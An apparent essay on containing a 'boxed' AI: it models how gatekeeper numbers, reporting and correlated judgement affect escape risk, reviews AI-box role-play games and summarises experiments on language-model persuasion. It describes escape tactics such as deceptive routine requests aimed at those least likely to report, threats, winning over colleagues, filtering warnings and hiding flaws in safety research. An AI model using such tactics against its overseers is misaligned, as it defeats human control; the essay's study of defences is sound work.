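Three gatekeepers could each check a claim carefully, in a different way, and still all fail for this reason. Their independence depends on where their information comes from as well as on who they are. The post recommends keeping copies of an AI from coordinating, for example by avoiding large shared memory banks, and giving AIs conflicting goals so that they expose one another's lies. But it warns that the AIs might collude, or might never be in a position to notice a lie. A project that uses the boxed AI to write its safety reports, or a copy of it to check them, should probably assume a high *c*.

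### People who refuse and raise the alarm

So far we have assumed that after a refusal the AI can move on to the next person without consequence. In practice, someone who turns down a suspicious request may report it, and the project can then shut the AI down. Let *r* be the chance that a person who refuses raises an alarm that ends the attempt.

Under the any-one rule, each approach has three possible outcomes. The AI wins with chance *p*. The person refuses and reports it with chance (1 − *p*) × *r*, and the attempt is over. Otherwise the person refuses and keeps quiet, and the AI tries someone else. If the pool of people is large, the AI keeps going until it either wins or sets off an alarm, so only the relative sizes of those two chances matter. It succeeds before any alarm with chance

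*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*).

With a *p* of 5%, this comes to 34% if one refuser in ten reports, 9.5% if half do, and 5.5% if nine in ten do. Without reporting, the AI would be practically certain to succeed against a large enough staff. Even modest reporting therefore removes most of the danger of having many employees, and near-universal reporting makes a very large staff almost as safe as a single gatekeeper. Staff size still matters somewhat when reporting is rare, since the 34% falls to 27% with ten employees instead of an unlimited number.

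These figures hold only if managers act on the alarm. If half of those who refuse make a report but managers act on only one report in five, the effective value of *r* is 10%, and the AI's chance is back up to 34%. There is some reason to expect low values. Scott Sagan of Stanford and Matthew Bunn of Harvard edited a book on employees who betray high-security organisations. In *Insider threats often ignored*, an article from Sagan's research centre, CISAC, they say the sheer scale of the red flags is perhaps their most striking lesson, yet many insider threats go unrecognised. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* adds that an AI which filters what its users read could keep a warning from reaching them, or summarise it uncharitably. To keep *r* high, a project would need a way to raise the alarm that doesn't run through the AI.

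Deceptive requests that look like routine work could have a much lower *r* than open attempts at persuasion, because a gatekeeper can refuse them without noticing anything to report. For example, she might decline to plug in a cable because she is busy. The AI could make many such requests, and it could start with the people it judged least likely to report it.

Babcock and colleagues describe a similar advantage for technical defences. Intrusion detection can penalise each failed attack on the container and keep the AI from building on partial successes. Without a penalty, the AI could keep trying indefinitely.

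### Repeated attempts and persuaded colleagues

More time can raise the AI's odds of escape in much the same way as a larger staff. A gatekeeper who is very unlikely to give way on any particular day may still be likely to do so at some point in ten years, and the AI needs to succeed only once. Sagan applies this reasoning to people in secure organisations in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017), where he describes insider threats as improbable from day to day but highly probable over time.

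The attempts aren't fully independent, however. Someone who has refused a hundred times may have become good at refusing, so the next attempt may be less likely to work than the first. Or she may be tired, lonely and fond of the AI by then, and easier to persuade. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* also lists repetition among the ordinary influences on belief, alongside what colleagues and authorities think. People who expect to hold out for years because they held out for a week are assuming that familiarity makes them harder to persuade.

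A long persuasion campaign is especially dangerous to a committee that must agree unanimously if its members' consent doesn't expire. If each member signs a release form that stays valid indefinitely, the AI can collect the signatures one at a time, waiting until each member is easier to persuade. If all the members have to agree on the same afternoon, they must all be persuadable at the same time. Two projects that both require unanimity could therefore have very different risks.

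People the AI has already won over may also help it. A comment on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI could start by finding and convincing a charismatic person. The commenter imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that attracts several talented people. They then work to discredit its opponents or win it the favor of a politician who normally avoids computers. Some of them might do this without being asked.

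This undermines the assumption that each gatekeeper decides separately. A guard who distrusts everything on the screen may still trust a friend of ten years, and the friend can talk to her at lunch, where nobody is keeping a transcript. Each new convert also makes the remaining sceptics look more unreasonable. So *p* may be 5% for the first person and far higher for the fifth. But the friend's sudden enthusiasm for releasing a dangerous AI might instead convince her that something is wrong. A project can make this more likely by telling its staff in advance to treat a colleague's change of mind as a warning sign.

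### Why extra guards can make a site less safe

Nuclear security has a similar argument about numbers. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards might make a site less secure. A new guard might be working for the attackers, and one traitor could disable the whole force. Each guard might also become less careful because others were on duty. And a larger force might make managers feel safe enough to take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested these ideas by simulating a simple security system. In the simulation, shared failures, such as those caused by a traitor, could make extra guards counterproductive. Carelessness wasted effort and made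 the shared failures worse. The managers' false confidence did not make the system backfire.

Carelessness is a serious risk in committees that review an AI's output. *Redundancy and Reliability*, an economics paper, models a team whose members each monitor a system for errors and all suffer if nobody finds one. Adding members creates more chances to catch an error but also gives each member more reason to leave the work to others, so a larger team may catch more errors or fewer.

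A simple case from game theory shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose that disaster follows if nobody reads a document properly, and that having to read it is a tenth as bad for each person as the disaster would be. One person alone will always read it. Two people who can't see what the other is doing will each skip it 10% of the time if they reason alike, so nobody reads it in 1% of cases. With ten people, each skips it about 77% of the time, and nobody reads it in 7.7% of cases. Requiring every member to agree offers little protection if they sign without reading.

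In his reply to Sagan, Bunn agreed that guards, unlike spare parts, affect one another's performance. He added that managers who need more guards in a hurry may shorten background checks, lower their standards, cut training or make the existing guards work longer hours. But he also saw ways in which numbers help. People are more likely to stay and fight, rather than run away, if they expect to win. A larger force has enough people to ensure that nobody is ever alone with a critical task. And when three attackers face five defenders, one traitor among the defenders is a disaster, but one among twenty may hardly matter.

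Bunn then showed how much the result depended on Sagan's arithmetic. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards each one's effectiveness is zero. Bunn changed only the size of the drop, to 15% of the current level, and six guards were then about 91% effective together. He concluded that nobody can work out from first principles how effectiveness changes with the number of guards, and recommended using data from mock attacks on real facilities.

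The same warning applies to the model of gatekeepers, which is harder to test because nobody can yet stage a mock attack by a superintelligence. Organisations can still test some of how human gatekeepers behave, for instance by planting a forged safety report and counting how many reviewers notice it and how many tell anyone. Babcock and colleagues similarly propose redundant outside supervision of an AI in real time, with varied drills to test the supervisors.

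### The dispute over committees

People discussing Yudkowsky's game online have disagreed for years over whether a committee would resist persuasion better than a lone guard. Defenders of committees say no competent organisation would rely on a lone guard for something so dangerous. They would require several people to be present whenever anyone talks to the AI, release it only if many people consent, and remove anyone who shows signs of being persuaded. They argue that a group of people who suspect one another is much harder to convince than one person.

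They also point out that a project can build the rule into its equipment. Cryptographers know how to split a key among several holders so that too small a group learns nothing about it, even with unlimited computing power. This would close the gap between the official rule and the hardware in Yudkowsky's suggested committee game, but it wouldn't make the holders any harder to persuade.

Critics reply that a superintelligence could easily manipulate one gatekeeper, and that adding more would make its task only slightly harder. They argue that every new person brings new weaknesses, and that if the project already had its best person on guard, each further recruit lowers the average quality of the group. The AI could win over the weakest member first and use that person to pressure the rest. It could start a quarrel to distract them. It could also tell each gatekeeper that one of the others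 is bound to give in, and that it will punish everyone except the person who frees it.

That last threat is much stronger under the any-one rule. If release needs everyone's consent, a gatekeeper who gives in alone cannot release the AI and has little reason to rush to act first. The lower average is also mainly a problem for the any-one rule, as the case of the three ordinary guards shows. Pressure from a persuaded colleague is a concern under both rules, and it is the critics' strongest objection to unanimous committees because it makes the members' decisions less independent.

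*The AI Box Box*, a forum post whose author doesn't have very high expectations of superintelligence, describes a more elaborate committee. One person talks to the AI but has no power to release it. That person makes a brief statement to a committee that the AI never meets, and the committee passes the statement on only if everyone agrees that it is solely about how to build a more trustworthy AI. Everyone involved takes a drug that impairs long-term memory, so that nobody can act on the AI's suggestions later. The author doesn't know of many suitable drugs, and says that alcohol works fairly well but would leave people open to manipulation.

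Apart from the drugs, this is a sensible way to lower both *p* and *c*. The AI can't see how the committee members react or adjust its case to each of them, and a short summary by someone else would remove much of the AI's eloquence. The plan offers less protection when the AI gives useful advice, because the committee still releases research on AI safety, and a misaligned AI could hide a flaw in it that no member can see. The author hopes to catch such flaws by comparing answers from several different AIs, which works only if the AIs don't share the same flaw or cooperate. The author also expects competition to pressure developers to weaken such slow safeguards.

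Babcock and colleagues see an advantage in having few gatekeepers. Most research on human error in security concerns ordinary people spread through a large company, but only a very few people need to deal directly with a boxed AI, so a project can screen and train them carefully. Those few could still face "extremely clever trickery". In the model's terms, careful selection lowers *p* and keeps *n* small, but the AI can concentrate all its efforts on the gatekeepers who remain.

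This advice doesn't conflict with having a committee, because the people who talk to the AI needn't be the people who release it. A project could let three well-trained people talk to the AI, require ten others to consent to a release, and allow anyone in the building to stop it. More people then make the AI's task harder, as long as the ten judge for themselves and no single person can release the AI by accident.

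### What each side assumes

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the rule, *p* and *c*. People who think that more gatekeepers mean more danger usually assume the any-one rule. Their argument works even if *p* is quite low, since 5% is enough with a large staff, but it also requires that people fail fairly independently and rarely report the requests they refuse. The any-one rule fits a company where many employees could copy or connect the AI without anyone else's approval.

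Defenders of committees assume the all-must-agree rule, a low or moderate *p*, and a *c* close to zero. The last assumption is the hardest to justify. People can choose a rule and enforce it with locks, and they can test whether staff raise the alarm. Keeping *c* low also requires sources of information that the AI hasn't influenced, and members who don't just follow the colleague they trust most.

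Those who think the number of gatekeepers barely matters assume that either *p* or *c* is close to 100%. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards a high *p* in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If *p* is 99.9%, a thousand gatekeepers who must all agree and who fail independently would release the AI more than a third of the time. But nobody has measured a value near that for determined guards. At 50%, ten such gatekeepers would release it less than once in a thousand tries.

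Their argument about Alice implies instead that *c* is close to 100%, because gatekeepers who can't recognise the hidden danger in a useful design will all approve it for the same reason.

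## Trials in which a person plays the boxed AI

The AI-box experiment, a game Yudkowsky proposed in his 2002 dialogue, is the closest thing to a measurement of *p*, the chance of winning over one particular gatekeeper. Neither player is superintelligent and the box contains nothing dangerous, so the results don't show how likely a real AI would be to succeed. But the games do test whether people who feel sure they would refuse are right.

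### The rules

Yudkowsky played his first two games with no agreed rules except secrecy and a two-hour minimum. After the second, he wrote a protocol that most later players have used with small changes.

The gatekeeper plays someone who knows the AI project well and is the only person with the power and the right to release the AI. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and willingly lets the AI out. Within the story, the AI may offer anything, but the person playing it may not offer a real bribe or make a real threat. The only real money involved is a sum, agreed in advance, that the AI player pays after losing. The losing player announces the result, and both players keep everything else secret unless they agree to publish it.

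Some of these rules help the AI player a lot. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, and until the minimum time is up she can't arrange to destroy the AI if it argues for its freedom. A real guard could do that, or just leave the room. Yudkowsky has suggested a harder version, in which the gatekeeper can end the game at any moment by declaring the AI destroyed, and has told her friends that she will do so immediately. The AI player can say one sentence before she does. Yudkowsky thought he had a decent chance of winning this version if the stake was large enough and his opponent believed she could keep a superhuman AI in a box, but he hadn't played it.

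The AI player also decides the result of every test in the story, though the gatekeeper is free to disregard it. If she demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and she can't reply that she tried it and the patients died. If she examines the AI's source code, the AI player tells her what she sees. If she wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week and the conversation continues. The gatekeeper therefore lacks independent tests and time to reflect, two of the better defences a real project would have.

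The gatekeeper has advantages of her own. Her opponent is an ordinary human with a few hours to persuade her, whereas a real AI might have years. She can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character to do so. She also has the final say in disputes about the rules, and the AI player gets no credit for tricking her.

The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly frees the AI, so a gatekeeper can win even if she has freed it in some other way without noticing. In one game, the gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucracy, constantly needing to check with somebody or explaining that the law forbade a test, and the frustrated AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes. By then the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals, round-the-clock video from people's phones, and a swarm of nanobots of its own design, which the gatekeeper's engineers had checked before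 releasing them into the atmosphere. In a real project, releasing the nanobots alone would have amounted to releasing the AI.

In a 2002 mailing list message, Yudkowsky wrote that the contest, unlike ordinary role-playing, need not give both sides a fair chance. He wrote that if the AI player had turned out to have no chance, that would have been a legitimate answer to the question.

### Yudkowsky's five games

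Yudkowsky beat Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. After those games, his policy was to play only people who actually wanted to use a box to contain a transhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine how one could persuade them. If such a person loses to a human, her failure to imagine how a superintelligence could persuade her is poor evidence that it couldn't.

Yudkowsky's accounts of the money differ. According to his 2002 page, he would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 for keeping the AI in the box, and the page mentions no payment from them to him. In a footnote to the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, he recalls betting a gatekeeper "their $20 against my $0" and says that the gatekeeper paid. He may have misremembered who was due to pay in the McFadzean game, or he may have been describing a different game. The discrepancy matters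 little for the gatekeeper's incentives, because on either account of a $20 bet, opening the box left the gatekeeper $20 worse off than refusing would have.

Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. These gatekeepers seemed to him more curious than convinced that a transhuman AI would fail. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

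Yudkowsky's record of three wins in five games is very small. The 95% confidence interval for his true success rate would run from roughly 15% to 95% if the games were a random sample, which they weren't. He also changed both the stakes and the kind of opponent partway through. He was already calling the results anecdotal in 2002, before he had lost a game.

A single honest win is still enough to refute the claim that no human could talk a forewarned person into opening the box under these rules. The two losses do much less to show that a superintelligence would fail, since nobody thinks Yudkowsky is as persuasive as one.

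### Later players

The fullest set of reports comes from Tuxedage, who played the AI five times in 2013 and won twice. Tuxedage lost the first game to a gatekeeper who held out for about six hours. In the second, Tuxedage beat a player called SoundLogic, who had won all his previous games as gatekeeper and lost $40 on this one. The rules were stricter than Yudkowsky's because the gatekeeper had to consider what the AI said and couldn't browse other websites during the game.

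Asked in the comments on the Tuxedage report whether he stood by his decision to let the AI out, SoundLogic first said he would be more interested in how he felt in a week or so. After a fair bit of thought, he said he didn't, and described the episode as something like a phase of wanting to let the AI out. Requiring gatekeepers to confirm a release after a week's wait would apparently have prevented this one. Yudkowsky's rules can't test such a delay, because the AI player can simply say that a week has passed.

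Tuxedage then lost two games in which the gatekeepers had each paid $300 to play and would have paid another $750 for losing. One gatekeeper, Alexei, had said publicly that it wasn't that hard to say no. He negotiated a rule change that let the gatekeeper, instead of the AI player, decide what was true in the story. He won, but said he had nearly lost a couple of times, and became convinced that he would have lost under the original rules.

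The other, anonymous gatekeeper held out for five hours and 17,000 words of chat. This gatekeeper had studied the earlier reports, worked out what kind of plan to expect and misled the AI player for much of the game. Tuxedage had assumed that only the AI side would prepare. Both players thought the published hints had decided the outcome. That is encouraging for training guards, although a superintelligence could presumably change its approach more easily than a human with a script. Tuxedage later reported a second win, also against an anonymous gatekeeper, but gave no details.

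pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, describes a win by someone who claimed no gift for persuasion and expected to lose. The gatekeeper had put the chance of losing at 0%, since his stated goal was to keep the AI in by any means.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game, from around early 2024, in which Datawitch gave in after about four hours to a housemate called Ra. Datawitch had at first thought a game hardly worth the time because the outcome seemed certain. No money was at stake. They sat in separate rooms and used only text, but Ra already knew Datawitch well, and a newly built AI would not usually know its guard that well.

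AI players have also failed quickly. Fjoelsvider, who believed that escape was easy, played with Tuxedage as gatekeeper and conceded after an hour and twenty minutes. *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* describes a game in which the AI player, Double, prepared a single plan that would have worked on Double. It had no effect on the gatekeeper, who guessed that it would have beaten about 15% of LessWrong's users, and Double eventually forfeited.

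These games add up as follows:

| AI player | Games | Wins for the AI player | What opening the box cost the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | 1 | Up to thousands of dollars |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 5 | 2 | $40 in one win, $750 in two losses, otherwise unknown |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | 1 | 0 | Unknown |
| pinkgothic, 2015 | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
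| Double | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Ra | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| The player who met the bureaucrat | 1 | 0 | Unknown |

The AI won seven of these fifteen games. This rate of about 47% is not a reliable estimate of *p*, because people chose which games to write up. In 2013 Tuxedage described AI wins as the exception among the many games played.

The players' forecasts may be more informative than the results. Before playing, four of the gatekeepers put the AI player's chances at 0%, less than 1%, 2%, and 1%. SoundLogic, who gave the 1% estimate, raised it to 10% after hearing about earlier games. Two of the four then opened the box. If each had a 10% chance of losing, two or more losses would happen only about one time in twenty. Selective reporting could explain some of this, but people seem to be bad at predicting their own resistance. The persuaders' predictions were no better. Tuxedage predicted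 a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous gatekeeper, and lost to both.

### What secrecy hides

Yudkowsky had two reasons for the secrecy rule. It spares the players embarrassment, and it stops outsiders from reading a transcript and deciding that they would never have fallen for that. The first is a good reason, but the second protects readers from one mistake while making the result almost impossible to check.

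A comment on Datawitch's post points out that a gatekeeper who says only "I let the AI out" might have taken a bribe, or agreed to report a false result to make people worry more about AI. She might also have lost for some reason that wouldn't apply to a real guard. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone, and there is no particular evidence of fraud. But many of the players care about the dangers of AI, and a gatekeeper who does could sincerely decide to open an imaginary box partly because a win for the AI would be useful publicity.

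Tuxedage tried to meet this objection by letting someone else read the logs. The gatekeeper from the first game read the SoundLogic log, and Alexei read the anonymous player's. Each confirmed that the game had happened and that nobody had broken the rules. That makes an outright hoax unlikely, though both readers were former opponents of Tuxedage, not sceptics chosen by the other side. The comment on Datawitch's post proposes that a trusted outsider read the log and publicly answer a few set questions, such as whether there was a bribe.

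pinkgothic published the logs with the gatekeeper's consent. They have a gap, because only the gatekeeper was recording the chat and he couldn't record all of it, so the two players reconstructed the missing part from memory. Readers reacted much as Yudkowsky had predicted. One said that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did if he were worried about an unfriendly AI. But he added that somebody would, and he thought the game showed very convincingly what would happen with a real boxed AI. Another accepted that the game was real and still couldn't quite believe the result. So the logs answered the suspicion of fraud fairly well. They left open how many other people would have given way.

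Privacy also changes how people play. Datawitch said things that would have been unwelcome on a public website, and believes the conversation would have gone differently without the promise of secrecy. Another commenter pointed out that a gatekeeper who expects publication has a strong incentive not to become known as the person who was fooled into letting the AI out. A sensible project would record every conversation with a boxed AI and have other people read it, so the private games probably make the AI's task easier than it would be in a well-run box.

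Unreported games could also skew the published results a lot. One reader of Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper, as expected, and wondered how many others had done the same without writing about it. If AI players win one game in ten, and people write up every AI win but only one in nine gatekeeper wins, half of the published games will be AI wins, which is close to the seven in fifteen above. Yudkowsky recommends that players publish their agreement to play before the game, which would fix this if everyone did it. Datawitch and Ra didn't publish theirs, although they told a few friends beforehand.

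### Who plays, and for what

Most players in these games belong to one online community and enjoy strange hypothetical arguments. One commenter on the Tuxedage report wondered whether they let the AI out because they are too willing to take arguments seriously, a weakness that the general population mostly lacks. Many gatekeepers also play because they are curious about how anyone could lose, which was the reason SoundLogic gave. A person who wants to hear the AI's arguments is not an ideal guard, and a real project could choose someone less curious.

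The selection of participants also works against the AI in some ways. These gatekeepers know more than most people about why releasing an AI might be dangerous, and they have volunteered to prove that they can refuse. The AI players are amateurs, usually programmers and hobbyists. One critic of the games argues that an experienced salesperson would do much better, but no one seems to have reported trying this.

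People willing to play the AI are scarce. One would-be gatekeeper, commenting on Tuxedage's report, complained that there were too few AIs and too many gatekeepers. Playing the AI can take hours of preparation and is often unpleasant. Tuxedage found some of the permitted tactics disgusting to invent and needed days to recover from the loss to Alexei. Tuxedage then raised the price of another game to $3,000, plus $3,000 more for a win, hoping that nobody would pay it.

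The low stakes are a more serious problem. A gatekeeper who releases the AI in the game knows that she is not endangering anyone. The gatekeeper who lost the first of Yudkowsky's high-stakes games made this criticism. He had decided beforehand not to care about the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought that Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone with a meaningful reason outside the game to hold out, such as money or status, and that this win had made Yudkowsky overconfident before his two losses.

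The record fits this view. The AI player won four of the five games in which the gatekeeper is known to have had $40 or less at stake, and one of the five with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake. With so few games, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in five. The groups also differed in other ways, since Alexei had changed the rules and the anonymous gatekeeper had prepared beforehand. Tuxedage's winnings would have gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the charity where Yudkowsky works, so a gatekeeper who liked the charity may have been less worried about losing the $750.

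There are two good replies to the criticism. First, a real gatekeeper would have much more to fear from opening the box, but also much more to gain if the AI could really cure a disease. Second, a bet on the outcome also distorts the result, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even if she comes to believe that releasing the AI would be right in the story. Players on another forum tried to use points to give gatekeepers reasons both to open the box and to keep it closed. They rolled dice to determine the AI's ethics and a series of crises that it offered to solve. Gatekeepers lost points for leaving a crisis unsolved, and many more for freeing an AI with goals they opposed.

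Datawitch accepts that the stakes are lower than in reality but replies that the gatekeeper's task is easier too, since she has to hold out for only two hours, against a human, and can't release the AI by accident. Datawitch considers the AI player's wins under these handicaps at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could win. "Weak" seems right, because the wins are decent evidence only that confident, informed people sometimes give way to a human when little depends on it. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could defeat a guard with a strong reason to refuse, as the strong claim requires.

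A larger test of that guard would cost little by the standards of AI research. One commenter on Datawitch's post offered to play gatekeeper and stake between $10,000 and $100,000 against a tenth as much from the AI player, but predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, an AI player with a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning would profit on average.

### Committees and language models

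Every game above had a single gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's protocol requires this, and doesn't even let the gatekeeper consult a friend during the game. But Yudkowsky also listed some variants for other people to try, three of which involve a committee:

- Several people play gatekeepers, and the AI player has to convince all of them, or a majority.
- One person plays a whole committee.
- Several people play the committee described earlier, which has an all-must-agree rule that any one member is able to break.

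No one appears to have reported running any of the three. Yudkowsky said he didn't have time for anything so complicated. The closest case is the bureaucratic gatekeeper, who kept consulting imaginary colleagues, and they approved the nanobots.

This is a large gap in the evidence, because a unanimous committee's protection depends on its members failing independently, and nobody has tested whether they would. The first and third variants could show whether a persuaded member wins over the others or alarms them. The second would reveal little about this, because one person would play all five members, so only that person would need to be persuaded.

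Another variant on the list has one gatekeeper and a third-party judge, who reads the chat and decides whether the AI got out through a dangerous gift. This version would also test release by deception and harmful advice. The player with the nanobots might well have won under these rules.

There seems to be no good trial in which a language model plays the boxed AI against human gatekeepers. Such a trial could fix many faults of the existing games. A model can play hundreds of times without getting upset, so researchers could randomly assign gatekeepers to low or high stakes, and to work alone or in a committee, and publish every result. They would have to look after the gatekeepers, since some players have found even the amateur version emotionally devastating. They would also need a model that would agree to play. In one informal attempt at a related role-play, Anthropic's Claude declined,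 giving as one reason that its answers might serve as a template for real manipulation.

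## Experiments in which AI models persuade people

Researchers have run many experiments in which a language model tries to change people's minds, though not about releasing an AI from a box. These experiments avoid the main faults of the role-play games because the researchers assign people to groups at random, include a control group, and report failures as well as successes. The persuader is also a real AI rather than a person playing one.

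### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI models and increasingly skilled humans persuade people. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion in 18,978 conversations. They preregistered each experiment, filing their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't later pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

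In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The results below are average shifts in agreement compared with that control group, in percentage points (pp). One pp is one point on the rating scale.

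The first human persuaders were 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. To find more talented persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters. All of them had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which policies everyone would argue about, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

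The AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The coached debaters were 43 of the original 56, who came back for the second experiment. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them read the AI's instructions and practise against the AI, which had beaten them earlier. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only about 1 percentage point, which could easily be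 chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, to check whether a few exceptional people had matched the AI without raising their group's average much. The most persuasive, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

The human persuaders had some handicaps. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or doctor might do better. Similarly, on a committee of gatekeepers, a colleague who has already given in could be more persuasive than the AI.

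Most of the effect wore off. The researchers questioned many of the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had dropped from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A project could therefore require gatekeepers to confirm their consent months later, much as a week's delay would apparently have kept SoundLogic from releasing Tuxedage. But a gatekeeper who talks to the AI every day might never spend months away from it, as these people did before the effect faded. The researchers say it is still an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

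### Where the advantage comes from

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues paired some people with an AI limited to the debaters' message length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points (margin of error about ±1.7).

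At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slower version made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims explained about 75%. People were also very bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the humans because it supplied more claims than a human can type, and the false ones helped about as much as the true ones.

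This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The slower AI also wrote shorter messages, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and length. The figure of 89% comes from only 13 groups. And more information doesn't always make an AI more persuasive, as Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In the first of their two experiments, four AI models argued with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. Conversations with the models raised support for one immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Telling the models to rely on information made little difference to how persuasive three of them were, but it cut the effect of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, from 17.1 points to 12.7.

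Another possibility is that AI models are good at working out what a particular person knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. In their game, a persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. Which facts to reveal depends on what the target already knows and cares about. The persuader can see this information in the easy version, but has to ask the target for it in the hard version.

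The first target was a simple computer program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's model o3 did very well in the easy version but no better than chance in the hard one, while human persuaders did moderately well in both. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only in the easy version. So o3 could persuade people despite being poor at finding out what its target was thinking.

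If each gatekeeper has a personal trigger, as Tuxedage suspected, a model like o3 would probably be bad at finding it. But if AI models persuade mainly by making a large number of claims, they may not need to find it, because the same approach could work on many different people. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants in 14 ways, by demographics, politics and psychology, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 resulting groups. This is some evidence that gatekeepers would react in similar ways, which is bad for a committee that relies on its members failing independently. Still, making a whole committee give in would take a much larger effect than moving most people slightly.

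The results also suggest that limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages would be an easy precaution, and a much less drastic one than Armstrong's low-bandwidth oracle. The limit would not make the AI harmless, though. Under it, the AI was still about as persuasive as a coached debater, who shifted people by nearly 10 percentage points, and several people playing the AI in the AI-box game have won while typing at human speed.

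### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper can agree with the AI and still not let it out, so the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did. The researchers worked with a British fundraising firm that had collected money for Save the Children for seven years. After a chat with either one of the firm's canvassers or Claude Opus 4.6, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

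Compared with a control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Letting an AI out is a yes-or-no decision, so the difference in how many people gave is more relevant here. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

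Some of the same researchers had already studied actions in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which describes two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. The researchers told AI models to get people to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that the models were trying to persuade them. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. To count as signing, a person had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

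The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, which tested 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, the correlation between a combination's effect on opinions and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18, which is also indistinguishable from zero. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the results for individual strategies fit the same pattern. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight at getting them to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

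This finding means that an AI's success at changing opinions is a poor guide to how well it would get a guard to act. The finding is about methods, so a person's opinions may still influence what they sign. A limit on the length of the AI's messages might also do less to stop it from getting a guard to act than to stop it from changing the guard's opinions, since information seems to matter less for actions.

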